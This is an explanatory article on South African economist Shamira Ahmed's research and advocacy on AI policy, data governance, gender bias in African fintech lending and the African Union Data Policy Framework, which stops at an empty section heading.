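# Shamira Ahmed on AI policy, data governance and the digital economy in Africa

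## Ahmed's career and the Data Economy Policy Hub

Shamira Ahmed is a South African economist who works on the rules for data and artificial intelligence in Africa. She founded and directs the Data Economy Policy Hub (DepHUB), a non-profit think tank in Johannesburg. Ahmed argues that AI reproduces the inequalities of the markets and institutions around it, and that African countries therefore need their own data rules and a real part in writing global ones.

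She put the first half of that argument most plainly in a late 2024 interview for Partnership on AI's *Shaping the Future of AI Policy*. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together technology companies, researchers and civil society groups. Ahmed said the biggest public misconception about AI is that it is neutral. She argued that AI production follows the same uneven power relations as other global industries, and that a long history of extracting human and natural resources has left many countries less able to adopt the technology. Her argument contains two claims that need different evidence. An audit of a particular system can test the first, that AI systems amplify bias by race, gender or income. The second, that AI widens the gap between countries, needs figures on investment, infrastructure and trade. Ahmed gave no such figures in the interview, so the case for the second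 claim has to come from her other work.

### From trade policy to digital policy

Ahmed studied economics, econometrics and international trade at the University of Johannesburg, and took a master's degree in international and development economics at the Australian National University. She was an assistant director at South Africa's Department of Trade and Industry before she joined Research ICT Africa, a digital policy research institute in Cape Town, as a senior researcher and economist in February 2020. The institute's announcement, *Welcoming Shamira Ahmed*, mentions her earlier research on consumer choice and on how South Africa could use trade agreements for its development. At the institute, she worked with the pricing team on markets and competition, and led projects on online platforms, digital work, electronic trade and the taxation of digital goods.

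Ahmed's publications over the next two years closely match that job description. Ahmed's contributor page on Africa Portal, an online library of African policy research, lists seven between August 2020 and December 2021. The first, *Smart Townships will Build Smarter Cities*, written with Alison Gillwald, deals with the urban areas that apartheid governments reserved for Black residents. In November 2020 the two published a paper on digital taxation, which involves taxing firms that sell online into countries where they may have no office. In March 2021 Ahmed, Naila Govan-Vassen and Tapiwa Chinembiri argued that COVID-19 had exposed the contradictions in social media taxes, which some African governments charge on the use of services such as WhatsApp. A working paper on digital labour in the Global South, Ahmed's term for countries outside the wealthy, mostly Western states, came out in December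 2021.

The other three papers concern women. One studies AI and gender in African fintech, or financial technology, and another looks at women's access to digital finance in South Africa and Nigeria during the pandemic. The earliest, which Ahmed wrote with Araba Sey in October 2020, states its thesis in its title, *An African Perspective on Gender and Artificial Intelligence Needs African Data and Research*. In it Ahmed, an economist who had worked on prices and taxes, asked who holds the data, which later became the subject of the think tank.

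### The think tank

Ahmed was running DepHUB by the 2022 World Science Forum, an international meeting on science policy. In her biography for that meeting, World Science Forum's *Ms Shamira Ahmed*, she described DepHUB as South Africa's first non-profit public-interest think tank founded by a Black woman. The wording changed soon afterwards, and DepHUB now calls itself the first independent think tank in South Africa founded by an Indigenous African woman. The hosts of Ahmed's later fellowships and talks repeat this self-description.

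DepHUB does policy research, market research, training and advisory work on the data economy of sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Data Economy Policy Hub (DepHUB)*, its profile for the digital government conference ICEGOV. An early example of its method is its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact*, sent in 2023 to the drafters of a United Nations agreement on digital cooperation. With the stated aim of gathering "collective African voices", DepHUB held open online discussions with people from several sectors across Africa between 22 February and 9 March, and wrote the text with various contributors. Three people signed it on behalf of a Mauritanian AI centre, a Kenyan centre concerned with whose knowledge counts in research, and an African Union panel on emerging technologies. Two weeks of online meetings is too little to support that aim well, though it is more consultation than many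 small organisations manage before such a deadline.

From September 2023 to June 2024, Ahmed was also a Policy Leader Fellow at the European University Institute in Florence. EUI's *Policy Leader Fellows 2023-24* lists her topic as data governance between states, with a focus on the digital trade rules of the African Continental Free Trade Area, under which African countries are opening their markets to one another. In late 2023, the D4D Hub, a European Union platform for digital cooperation with other regions, named DepHUB, represented by Ahmed, chair of its advisory group for civil society and academia. DepHUB is also a founding partner of the South African AI Association.

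These advisory roles give a small Johannesburg organisation access to discussions of digital policy among European and UN officials, but no vote on laws or treaties.

### Data governance and the bodies that shape it

Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, hold, share, move and profit from data. It includes privacy laws, trade agreements that let companies store their customers' records abroad, and a statistics office's decision to publish a data set.

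AI depends on these rules because developers build most AI systems by training them on data. A model for planning refuse collection has nothing to learn from if the city keeps no records of its waste. If the city keeps records only for its richer districts, the model will plan well for those districts and badly for the rest. In advice to a UN working group, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data warned that the scale, complexity and persistence of AI systems can make failures harder to detect, correct or reverse. One of the guiding principles in *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the UN's advisory body on AI, is that governments should develop the rules for AI alongside the rules for data.

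The African Union describes data as "a strategic asset" in the foreword to its Data Policy Framework. DepHUB holds that data has no value in itself, and that gaps and bias in data sets limit who benefits from decisions based on them. These views are compatible if data is an asset only for those with the skills, computers and legal rights to use it. On that reading, a country can produce a lot of data and earn little from it. This is why Ahmed treats data rules as economic policy, with a much wider scope than privacy.

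Ahmed's work often involves the African Union, the G20 and Think20 (T20). The African Union is the organisation of the continent's 55 states. It can agree on common policies, but its guidance on data, to which Ahmed contributed, does not bind its members. The G20 is a forum of major economies, which the African Union joined as a permanent member in 2023. T20 is the network of think tanks that sends policy proposals to the G20, and through it Ahmed has been able to reach governments that DepHUB could hardly reach alone.

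### The circular economy and the twin transition

Alongside DepHUB, Ahmed founded the Artificial Intelligence for Circularity Exchange, a platform for debate on how AI might support a circular economy in Africa. A circular economy keeps materials in use through repair, reuse and recycling instead of discarding them. Ahmed's OECD speaker profile describes the platform's goal as an AI-led "twin transition", in which a country becomes greener and more digital at the same time and plans the two changes together. Ahmed adds the word "just", meaning that poorer people and countries should share the gains and not carry most of the burden.

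Ahmed set out the economic reasoning in 2022, in Research ICT Africa's *Beneficial artificial intelligence (AI) and sustainable development through circularity*. The paper starts with what economists call "industries without smokestacks", such as tourism, logistics, food processing and remote office services. These industries are among Africa's most dynamic, and Ahmed expects them to be among those that gain most from AI. She argues that if their firms adopted AI on circular principles, African economies could waste less, ease their energy shortages and depend less on exporting raw materials.

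In the same text, Ahmed lists what many African countries lack for using AI at all: infrastructure, digital skills, developed capital markets, research funding, adequate laws and enough users to make a digital system worth running. The difficulty is that several of these gaps are close to the ones AI-led circularity is supposed to close. A country short of electricity cannot count on a technology that uses a lot of power to fix the shortage, unless someone pays for the initial investment. Ahmed presented the piece as the plan for a policy paper, and her central question was whether AI can help at all.

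Research ICT Africa's *Artificial intelligence and the circular economy in Africa* (March 2022), an article from the same research programme, is more sceptical. According to the article, most of the research in favour of AI-led circularity comes from high-income countries, and reliable African data on consumption and waste are missing. The risks it lists include biased algorithms, unequal access and the energy that AI itself consumes. Efficiency may also conflict with fairness. For example, a system that cuts a firm's waste might also cut the income of people who collect that waste for a living. The article calls for practical cases from economies unlike the wealthy ones. The institute's own planned next step was only to set a research agenda and frame questions for further study with the African Circular Economy Network.

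Ahmed's account of the obstacles has since shifted. In 2022 she stressed domestic gaps. When Partnership on AI asked her in 2024 about the most significant barriers to AI adoption, she pointed to international institutions and value chains rooted in the extraction of resources by more powerful nations. Both accounts can be true, since a history of extraction may explain why the infrastructure is missing, but the remedies differ. A government can address domestic gaps through its own ministries of energy, education and finance, but it would have to negotiate internationally to change those institutions and value chains.

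### The Policy Network on AI

Ahmed has pursued the environmental question furthest in the Policy Network on AI, an open working group of the UN's Internet Governance Forum. The forum has brought together governments, companies, engineers and civil society every year since 2006 to discuss internet policy, and it makes no binding rules. It launched the network in May 2023, after participants at its 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa proposed it. The forum's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025) lists a Global South perspective on AI policy as one of the network's aims.

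The network's second report, by Levy, Pajaro Velasquez and colleagues (2024), came out in December 2024 and has separate parts on liability, the environment, the compatibility of national AI rules, and labour. Ahmed and Mohd Asyraf Zulkifley of Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia led the environment group, which drafted its part with six other contributors from Asia, Africa and Europe. All of them were volunteers. The wider network commented on the draft in October, in writing and at two online workshops.

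The group studied the value chain of generative AI, which produces text, images or other new content. The chain runs from computer chips through cloud platforms, large general-purpose models and the hubs that distribute them, to applications and services. The group argues that policy on AI and the environment concentrates on making computers more energy-efficient and so misses the mining, water use and waste elsewhere in the chain. The October draft, the Internet Governance Forum's *Environmental Sustainability and the Generative AI Value Chain* (2024), connects this with inequality between countries. Much of the mining and processing of critical minerals takes place in poorer countries, where small organisations often cannot afford to run generative AI themselves and have to rely on large foreign providers. These countries are therefore disadvantaged at both ends of the chain, which is the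 most concrete version of Ahmed's general claim about AI and inequality in her environmental work.

The draft's numbers are weaker than its argument. The world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022 and formally collected and recycled 22 percent of it. That total covers all electrical goods, from refrigerators to phones, with no separate figure for AI. The draft also cites a 2019 study to claim that training a model like GPT-3 emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. But OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and the study's figure was for an automated search through many model designs, which takes far more computing than one training run. The underlying problem, as the group itself says, is that most developers do not publish the data needed for a proper estimate.

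Its first recommendation, which follows from that gap, is that governments and international organisations create standard measures of generative AI's environmental impact across the whole chain. These would help only if companies had to report against them, which the summary of the recommendations does not require. The group also wants policies for reusing and recycling hardware, and data governance that takes environmental effects into account and gives countries fair access to data. It wants rich countries' development aid to pay for sustainable AI infrastructure, open-source tools and local expertise in low- and middle-income countries. Ahmed told Partnership on AI that current aid fosters dependency, so this proposal relies on a system that she thinks needs reform first.

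The group also recommends supporting local firms and universities that develop AI for climate purposes. It calls for "decolonial socio-technical foresight", an exercise in which poorer countries use their own priorities to work out what future with AI they want before they adopt plans from elsewhere. Finally, it recommends that UN bodies on climate and those on digital technology coordinate their work.

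Ahmed (2024) presented *Environmental Sustainability & the Generative AI Value Chain* at one of the October workshops. According to her slides, generative AI uses more energy than older, task-specific AI and has only limited direct environmental uses, while the older kind is better suited to saving energy and monitoring ecosystems. The published report is in some tension with this comparison, since it recommends incentives for generative AI in climate work, with case studies on forest fires in South-East Asia and air quality in Ghana. Judging by the slides, a government with little money would do better to start with the older tools.

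In 2025 the network shifted its focus from environmental policy to its own future. Its members discussed how the forum could become a central place for debate on AI, and prepared speaking points from the earlier reports for use at other meetings. Ahmed's own work moved to quantum technologies, which use the physics of very small particles for computing, measurement and communication. According to LAS Art Foundation's *Shamira Ahmed*, she co-wrote a brief that year for UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, on human rights and the global governance of these technologies. Most countries have yet to write rules for them.

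## The 2021 study of AI and gender in African fintech

Ahmed did her most detailed work on bias in AI while at Research ICT Africa. Her 2021 paper, *A Gender perspective on the use of Artificial Intelligence*, covers fintech in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana. She asked what opportunities AI creates there, what exclusions it creates or worsens, and how its introduction affects gender equality in each part of the industry. She presented the paper that June at a conference of the International Telecommunications Society.

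The study follows from a policy brief of the year before, *An African perspective on gender and artificial intelligence needs African data*. In it, Sey and Ahmed (2020) argued that algorithms learn from data sets that have historically left out women, and that African scholars had published very little on the problem. They asked policymakers to collect data separately for women and men, to support research on how AI affects each, and to check whether foreign data and studies fit local conditions. The fintech paper supplies some of the African research they wanted, though it relies heavily on foreign studies.

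Ahmed combined desk research on published statistics and company listings, case studies of the four countries, and semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares open questions and follows up on the answers. She interviewed executives, senior engineers, product developers, regulators and AI practitioners. She quotes them anonymously and does not say how many there were. She chose the four countries because she had evidence that financial firms there already used AI, and she meant the case studies to explain each country, not to support predictions about others.

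The paper treats fintech as an ecosystem with five parts: start-ups, technology developers, governments, traditional financial institutions and customers. This model, which Ahmed took from earlier business research, is useful because it shows how one barrier leads to another. If few women train as engineers, few will found companies or design products, and the products may then suit women badly and attract fewer of them. Ahmed calls this a vicious cycle. She acknowledges that the model leaves out mobile network operators and large technology companies. That is a serious gap for Kenya, where the phone company Safaricom runs M-Pesa, the country's dominant mobile money service, which lets people store and send money by phone without a bank account.

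### The barriers in each part

Ahmed estimated the number of start-ups as of May 2021 from LinkedIn and the business database Crunchbase. She counted only firms with headquarters in the four countries and relied on what they had made public about their use of AI.

| | South Africa | Nigeria | Kenya | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fintech firms | 200–250 | 200–250 | 50–100 | 0–50 |
| Firms using AI | 15–20 | 20–25 | 10–15 | 5–10 |
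| Women founders or top executives in firms using AI | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–10 | 1–5 |
| Women in senior data science or engineering posts in those firms | 0 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 0 |

In total, 50 to 70 of some 450 to 650 firms used AI, or very roughly one in ten. Most of them used it to serve other businesses, for example with chatbots, identity checks and the automation of repetitive work. Using AI to lend directly to people was still rare. Ahmed concludes that Kenya had the most women in top positions, but the ranges overlap too much to be sure. It is clearer that few women held senior data posts, and none did in South Africa or Ghana. Ahmed attributes the shortage of women founders partly to investors who favour men, and adds that most South African fintech founders are white men, so race matters there as well as gender.

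The barrier to women becoming technology developers begins at school. In 2017 the quality of mathematics and science education was below the world median in every country except Kenya. Fewer girls than boys go on to study technical subjects. Ahmed also blames a lack of role models and the way workplaces treat women who qualify. One interviewee said there were so few female computing graduates to choose from that "we can't even employ them even though we would like to".

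A few large banks dominate the market in each country. Their female executives work mostly in human resources, marketing and corporate governance, away from decisions about technology. The banks had begun closing branches before the pandemic, citing efficiency as one reason. The closures make a phone more important for anyone who needs a bank, though Ahmed does not show that they hurt women more than men.

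Few women sit on the boards of financial regulators or lead central banks. All four countries had data protection laws, as well as policies to bring more women into the financial system, but none had rules specifically for fintech companies, which operated under older financial law. Ahmed points out that regulators need their own AI specialists, and one interviewee feared that local talent would go to large technology companies instead.

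The barriers for customers are the easiest to measure. Ahmed took her phone figures from Research ICT Africa's 2018 After Access survey. Her account figures come from 2017 data in Findex, a World Bank survey of how adults use financial services. Each cell gives the percentage for men, then for women.

| | South Africa | Nigeria | Kenya | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | 83 / 85 | 70 / 57 | 84 / 68 | 61 / 58 |
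| Smartphone | 60 / 43 | 26 / 19 | 38 / 28 | 34 / 23 |
| Bank account | 58 / 56 | 47 / 28 | 86 / 78 | 62 / 54 |
| Mobile money | 19 / 25 | 7 / 4 | 77 / 78 | 44 / 42 |

Women were less likely than men to have a smartphone or a bank account in all four countries, and the gap in accounts was widest in Nigeria, at 19 percentage points. But South African women were slightly more likely than men to own a phone and more likely to use mobile money. In Kenya, women and men used mobile money about equally.

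But several of these numbers are unreliable. A month later, Ahmed and her colleague Tapiwa Chinembiri published a brief on women's digital finance in South Africa and Nigeria, the Covid-19 Responses for Equity Initiative's *Navigating COVID-19* (2021). It puts South African mobile money use at 19 percent for both sexes, and men's smartphone ownership at 50 percent instead of 60. The World Bank's *The Little Data Book on Financial Inclusion 2018* (2018) also gives 19.0 percent as the mobile money figure for all South African adults. If 19 percent of men used mobile money, the figure for women could not have been 25 percent, so the higher rate for South African women is probably an error.

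The account figures have problems too. According to the World Bank, slightly more South African women than adults overall had an account of some kind (70.0 percent against 69.2 percent). The paper's figure of 78 percent for Kenyan women with a "bank account" matches the World Bank's figure for accounts of any kind, including mobile money. Only 55.7 percent of all Kenyan adults had an account with a financial institution. Both sources show a large gender gap in Nigeria.

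Ahmed and Chinembiri also looked at what it costs to get online. In late 2020 a gigabyte of mobile data cost $6.09 on average in South Africa and $2.63 in Nigeria. They link high prices to a lack of competition. On the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, both countries' mobile markets exceeded 2,500, the usual threshold for a highly concentrated market. Price cannot fully explain internet use, since 50 percent of South Africans used the internet and only 30 percent of Nigerians did, despite Nigeria's lower data prices. The Covid-19 Responses for Equity Initiative brief lists other obstacles for women, such as missing identity documents, lower financial independence and social norms. Because these obstacles fall under different ministries, Ahmed and Chinembiri ask for "transversal" policy, coordinated across ministries. They add that opening an account for a poor woman does not by itself improve her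 life or her business.

### How a credit model could discriminate

Ahmed expects AI to carry these gaps into lending. She takes much of the reasoning from a 2021 guide for lenders by Women's World Banking, a non-profit that works on women's access to finance. The process has several steps:

1. A lender collects records of past customers, such as account activity, phone use and loan repayments. Women who have no account or smartphone leave fewer records.
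2. Past decisions shape the records. If loan officers turned away creditworthy women, the lender never learned that they would have repaid.
3. The lender trains a model to find patterns that distinguish people who repaid from people who did not. With less information about women, the model may miss the signs that a woman is a good borrower.
4. The model scores new applicants, and the lender refuses those below a threshold or charges them more.
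5. The women it refuses build up no repayment history, so the next round of training data has the same gap.

Women's World Banking's *Algorithmic Bias, Financial Inclusion, and Gender*, a summary of the guide, likewise warns that a model can amplify bias as it keeps learning from itself.

Deleting gender from the data does not reliably break this chain, because other details can stand in for it. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) removed gender from Taiwanese credit records and tried to predict it from what remained. Marital status, age and credit limit were among the strongest clues. Given one man and one woman at random, their model would correctly tell which was which about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The remaining data therefore partly reveal gender, but this does not by itself prove that a lender would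 treat women worse.

A simple calculation from Ahmed's figures illustrates how large the gap in records might be. Among 100 men and 100 women in Nigeria, 47 of the men and 28 of the women would have accounts, so women would supply 28 of 75 account records, or about 37 percent. In South Africa, with 58 men and 56 women, the share would be about 49 percent. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported Findex figures of 51 percent for men and 27 percent for women, which would lower the Nigerian share to about 35 percent. The World Bank's figures would raise the South African share to about 51 percent.

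Lending decisions can be unbiased even if women make up a smaller share of the records. Accuracy depends on how many women the data cover and how well the records reflect their behaviour, and 37 percent of a million records is still a lot of information. Lenders also need repayment histories above all, and a woman with an account may never have had a loan. Where there is little data on women, their scores will be less precise, but the errors could make them look safer as well as riskier. These errors lead to unfair refusals if the lender treats uncertainty as risk or if the records reflect past discrimination.

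According to Women's World Banking's *In a world of gender bias, Lendingkart's AI-based credit model stands apart*, the Indian lender Lendingkart gave men and women similar scores and approved them at about the same rate, and they repaid equally well. By contrast, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American fintech platform and found that its model overestimated the risk of lending to women. The model did not use gender, as fair lending law requires, and Coots and colleagues found that including it would correct the error. Ahmed describes unfairness caused by a shortage of women in the data, but here the cause was the missing variable, so banning the use of gender as a safeguard can leave women worse off.

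### Why a refusal is hard to contest

Traditional credit scoring often uses simple statistical formulas in which each factor has a visible weight. A lender can tell an applicant that a missed payment lowered her score, and she can show that she made the payment or wait until her record improves. More complex models, known as black boxes, combine many factors in ways that even their developers struggle to explain. Ahmed argues that a fair system requires lenders to explain refusals. Without an explanation, the applicant does not know which record to correct or what to change before she applies again, and she has little chance of proving discrimination.

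Opacity is less of an obstacle for a regulator. Coots and colleagues found the bias at the American platform by comparing predicted risk and profits with what borrowers actually did. This requires access to the loan data and knowing which borrowers were women, but not a full explanation of the model. The separate data on women and men that Sey and Ahmed request would therefore help regulators check for bias. A lender that never records gender protects its customers' privacy but makes this kind of check very difficult.

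### How far the evidence goes

In the summary of Research ICT Africa's *A gender perspective on the use of artificial intelligence*, Ahmed concludes that AI in existing African fintech ecosystems is likely to amplify gender bias. The limitations she describes make "likely" too strong. Few of the firms used sophisticated automated decisions, so she could observe almost no effects on borrowers. She interviewed few women and lists no customers among her interviewees. She argues, fairly, that the male majority reflects the industry, but as a result the people with the most to lose appear mainly as survey percentages. She also says that the findings cannot be generalised.

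Ahmed acknowledges that the evidence that AI is biased comes largely from richer countries, and she did not audit any African lending model. Much of her account of credit scoring draws on Women's World Banking's *Algorithmic Bias Primer*, which describes itself as "part thought experiment and part primer". She therefore only partly answers her second question, how AI affects gender equality in each part of the ecosystem. She documents the inequality that existed before AI and infers how AI will affect it.

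Research ICT Africa presents as a key finding that a "tech bro culture" keeps women out of the industry and holds back products designed for them. The staff figures support the first claim. Supporting the second would require comparing the products of firms with and without women in charge, which Ahmed does not do. Her paper gives good reason to test lending models before they are widely adopted, but it is much weaker evidence of what those tests would find.

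Ahmed also thought AI might help, by counteracting a loan officer's prejudice or by using other kinds of data to assess people with no credit history. There is now some support for the second idea. In *Gender-Differentiated Digital Credit Algorithms Using Machine Learning*, a working paper on a large Mexican fintech lender, transactions on a delivery app helped predict whether people without a credit history would repay.

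### Developments since 2021

AI lending in Africa has grown well beyond what Ahmed could study. The OECD's *Harnessing AI in Finance for Financial Inclusion in Africa* reports that AI credit scoring in Ethiopia has helped more than 380,000 small businesses borrow $150 million without collateral, or about $400 each. Lenders in Zambia and Kenya also use AI to provide credit. The OECD presents these as successes for financial inclusion, but does not say how many borrowers were women or how often the models refused female applicants. By 2024, 45 of 169 licensed fintech providers in Nigeria claimed to use AI, but only 13 explained how, and none appeared to offer an AI product designed for women.

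Evidence from borrowers is limited. The mobile lender Tala surveyed more than 800 Kenyans, and Ngugi (2024) reported in *Women face discrimination in accessing loans, new survey shows* that 65 percent of the women saw moderate to extreme gender bias in financial services. Because this figure measures perceptions of the whole sector, it cannot distinguish bias in algorithms from bias among loan officers.

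The gaps in access that worried Ahmed have narrowed in some countries but not in others. According to FinDev Gateway's *Financial Inclusion in Sub-Saharan Africa*, 52 percent of women and 64 percent of men in the region had a financial account in 2024. Microfinance Gateway's *Financial Inclusion* puts the gap in Nigeria at 22 percentage points, which is no better than in Ahmed's table. CGAP, a research partnership on financial inclusion, reports more progress in the other countries, with Ghana halving its gap in accounts since 2021 and Kenyan women now holding mobile money accounts at the same rate as men.

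Across the region, GSMA's *Progress in closing the mobile money gender gap has stalled* found that women were 25 percent less likely than men to have a mobile money account in 2024. The gap was five points wider than in 2021, even though mobile money had spread to 40 percent of adults. Most women and men still lack smartphones, which supply much of the data for newer credit models. In sub-Saharan Africa, 29.3 percent of women had one in 2024, compared with 32.9 percent of all adults, according to the World Bank's *Little Data Book 2025*. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *African women's report 2021* (2022) estimated that only around 12 percent of African women had the digital skills that online finance requires.

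In 2021 Ahmed wrote that none of the four countries had a national AI strategy. The OECD now lists AI strategies or policies in all four. Ghana's strategy for 2023 to 2033 promotes automated credit scoring and proposes pilot projects with the central bank. Kenya's strategy for 2025 to 2030 covers data governance and ethics but has no provisions specific to finance, although Kenyan firms already use AI in lending.

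## The African Union's data framework and trade in southern Africa

A lender or online shop that works across borders has to follow the data rules of every country it serves. The African Union has long tried to align those rules, and in February 2022 its Executive Council endorsed a Data Policy Framework for the continent. CIPESA's *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework Brief* describes the framework as an authoritative reference that does not legally bind member states.

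Ahmed's think tank, DepHUB, later studied the framework with support from CIPESA, which works on digital policy in eastern and southern Africa. The 2024 study assessed whether the framework suits digital trade in the Southern African Customs Union (SACU), whose members are Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho, Namibia and South Africa. Ahmed concluded that the framework is an essential starting point but has serious gaps, and that binding regional rules may serve SACU better.

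### What the framework asks for

The African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) covers industrial and public data as well as personal data. The African Union asks every state to pass a personal data law and set up an independent data protection authority to enforce it. The authority should be able to warn companies, ban them from processing data and stop transfers to countries with inadequate protection. The African Union estimated that 32 of its 55 members had some form of personal data regulation at the time. Few had an authority, and many of those lacked money or powers.

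States should also make data interoperable, so that computer systems in different organisations and countries can exchange and use it. For example, a customs office can process an electronic invoice from abroad only if its software can read the format. The African Union recommends open standards for public data and a right for people to move their data from one company to another.

The framework also calls for transversal policy, which ministries and regulators plan together. Opening a market to foreign digital services can bring in investment but also strengthen large global platforms, whose profits African tax authorities struggle to trace. Some governments have responded with social media taxes, which raise the cost of getting online for their own citizens. A trade ministry or tax office acting alone is likely to miss these effects.

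The African Union Commission, the organisation's executive arm, should also work with regional bodies to develop a mechanism for cross-border data flows that allows for differences in countries' technology and laws. It should draw up common categories of data and work with national authorities to create a body that oversees transfers of personal data within Africa.

The African Union leaves governments to decide how freely data can leave their countries. It sets out the advantages and drawbacks of three approaches. The United States lets data leave with few conditions, the European Union allows transfers once certain safeguards are in place, and China and Russia require government approval and often local storage. Neighbours that choose differently will have incompatible rules unless the cross-border mechanism reconciles them.

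### Ahmed's part in the framework

LAS Art Foundation lists the framework among the publications to which Ahmed contributed, and her ICEGOV biography calls her contribution significant. Neither identifies a passage that she wrote. The framework's acknowledgements name more than 20 people from African Union bodies, UN agencies, development banks and other organisations, but not Ahmed. They thank Research ICT Africa for financial and technical support without naming any of its staff, so her absence is weak evidence about her role.

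According to Research ICT Africa's *African Union Data Policy Framework*, the Commission engaged the institute in 2021, with support from the German development agency GIZ, to help a task team draft the framework. Ahmed's work at Research ICT Africa at the time included electronic trade and the taxation of digital goods, both of which the framework covers at length. She may well have worked on those parts, but the overlap does not prove it.

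The framework's reference list includes Ahmed's 2021 study of AI and gender in fintech and a 2020 discussion paper she wrote with seven colleagues for a forum of southern African parliaments. The drafters cite the 2020 paper twice. They use it to define data sovereignty as the view that a state should protect and control data produced in or passing through its national internet infrastructure. They also cite it for the common position that data transfers depend on adequate protection in the receiving country, a condition that matters a great deal for trade within SACU.

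### DepHUB's three criticisms

In *Can the AU Data Policy Framework (DPF) support Digital Trade in SACU?*, Ahmed summarises DepHUB's paper and policy brief under the headings approach, implementation and scope. The summary states each criticism of the framework in a few sentences, without the supporting evidence, but readers can check the criticisms against the framework's text.

Ahmed argues that the framework presents only the benefits of two regulatory tools, fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) licensing and regulatory sandboxes. Under FRAND licensing, a company must share a data set on fair terms if its competitors need it. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a new product, often under relaxed rules.

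Ahmed is right that the drafters mention no drawbacks of FRAND licensing or sandboxes, but the charge of "overemphasis" is hard to defend. FRAND licensing appears in a single recommendation on platforms and cloud providers, and sandboxes are mentioned briefly four times. The lack of detail is the bigger problem. Somebody has to decide on a fair price for data, and a small regulator could easily lose that argument to a global platform. If foreign companies can also claim access, the licensing rule might help them acquire African data cheaply.

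Ahmed also wants to prioritize cross-border data flows alongside data sovereignty and mutual recognition agreements, in which countries accept each other's rules. The framework is closer to this position than her summary suggests. One of its objectives is to let data move as freely as possible while states keep their power to regulate. The African Union warns that strict local storage rules can raise companies' costs and expose data to attack, and it recommends common criteria for judging whether a country protects data adequately.

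Arnold (2026) makes a fuller case for sandboxes in *Advancing Regional Regulatory Sandbox Cooperation for Data-Driven Growth in SADC*, which covers the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a larger regional body that includes all five SACU states. She argues that sandboxes let regulators and companies test data-driven technologies under controlled conditions while protecting people's rights. A regulator could, for instance, check how a lender's credit model treats women before the lender offers it nationally. This would provide the evidence on borrowers that Ahmed's fintech study lacked.

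Arnold finds that most sandboxes in the region are for fintech and are poorly coordinated across borders. Data protection authorities, many of them new and short of money, take little part, and the trials rarely deal with privacy, liability or cross-border data sharing. This supports Ahmed's call for a more balanced view, since a trial without a privacy regulator is a poor test of whether a product protects its users' data. Arnold recommends building regulators' capacity and creating a common regional framework for sandboxes. This is compatible with Ahmed's criticism, because Ahmed does not ask governments to give up sandboxes.

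Ahmed objects that the framework relies for its implementation on national data protection authorities and on a Commission with limited capacity. The framework's own plan supports her objection. Of its 16 activities, the Commission leads or jointly leads eight. Member states also lead or jointly lead eight, including all the work of turning the guidance into national law. Regional economic communities share the lead on only three. The list of these communities includes SADC but not SACU, so a customs union that already coordinates trade policy has no assigned role. Ahmed has also called for the Commission to join a G20 committee, which would add to its workload.

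The drafters knew that capacity was a problem. After the endorsement, Research ICT Africa began helping the Commission with an implementation plan that was to include a tool for assessing capacity. But ECDPM, a European think tank that works on Africa, finds that states still apply continental digital policies inconsistently and that some restrict data flows by requiring data to be stored locally.

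The criticism of the framework's scope is the least accurate as worded. Ahmed writes that it does not include "all the dimensions of data interoperability, gender inequality, and environmental sustainability". But interoperability is one of the framework's guiding principles and has its own section. The drafters discuss technical standards, legal harmonisation and the political will to share data. They say much less about whether organisations mean the same thing by the same data, for example whether two customs offices define "small business" the same way. Ahmed is right if she means the coverage is incomplete.

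In two short passages on gender, the framework recommends gender-diverse teams to manage data and codes of ethics that make women and girls less likely to be harmed or excluded. Neither passage includes Ahmed and Araba Sey's 2020 request that governments collect separate data on women and men. The African Union also recommends more sustainable electricity for digital infrastructure and asks governments to consider environmental effects when they plan data centres. The framework does not connect gender or the environment to trade, and a fair criticism is that it gives a trade ministry almost nothing to act on in either area.

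The framework already includes Ahmed's main remedy, a transversal approach that improves both infrastructure and people's digital skills. Her case for going further therefore depends mostly on how the framework is implemented and whether binding rules would work better.

### One shop's data in two countries

A South African online shop that also sells in Namibia might want to store its customers' names, addresses and purchases with a hosting company in Windhoek. Section 72 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act allows the shop to send personal information to a third party abroad only on certain grounds. These grounds include the customer's consent, or a law, binding corporate rules or a contract that holds the recipient to an adequate standard of protection.

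Namibia had no general data protection act when DepHUB made its assessment, so the shop could not have relied on Namibian law. It would probably have signed a contract committing the hosting company to protection close to the South African standard. A large retailer can pay lawyers to draft such a contract, but a small shop might keep its data in South Africa instead, and the Namibian company would lose the business.

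No general Namibian act would have restricted a Namibian shop that wanted to store data in South Africa. But South Africa's act also covers foreign companies that use equipment in the country to process personal data, so the shop would probably have had to comply with it even if it had no South African customers.

In the first case, where the receiving country has no data protection law, the African Union's framework points to contracts between the parties as a way to create obligations. It also recommends common criteria, which could eventually simplify such contracts, but this recommendation doesn't give either shop a right to move its data.

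The African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade* contains the digital trade rules for the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA). States that ratify it must allow transfers of data, including personal data, for digital trade by companies from other member states. They may not require those companies to use local servers as a condition of doing business, and they must have a legal framework that protects the personal data of people who trade digitally.

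If both countries ratified, Namibia would need such a framework, which would help Namibian hosting companies meet the South African test. South Africa could keep section 72 if it served a legitimate public policy objective, did not discriminate arbitrarily and went no further than necessary. Section 72 would probably meet these conditions, since it protects privacy and leaves companies several ways to transfer data. The shop might still need its contract, but South Africa would have to justify any stricter limit.

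The right does not cover information that governments hold, such as public health records, whereas the framework does cover public data. An annex on data transfers also sets out which policy objectives can justify restrictions, so how far the right extends depends largely on how broadly the annex defines those objectives.

### Binding rules or flexible guidance

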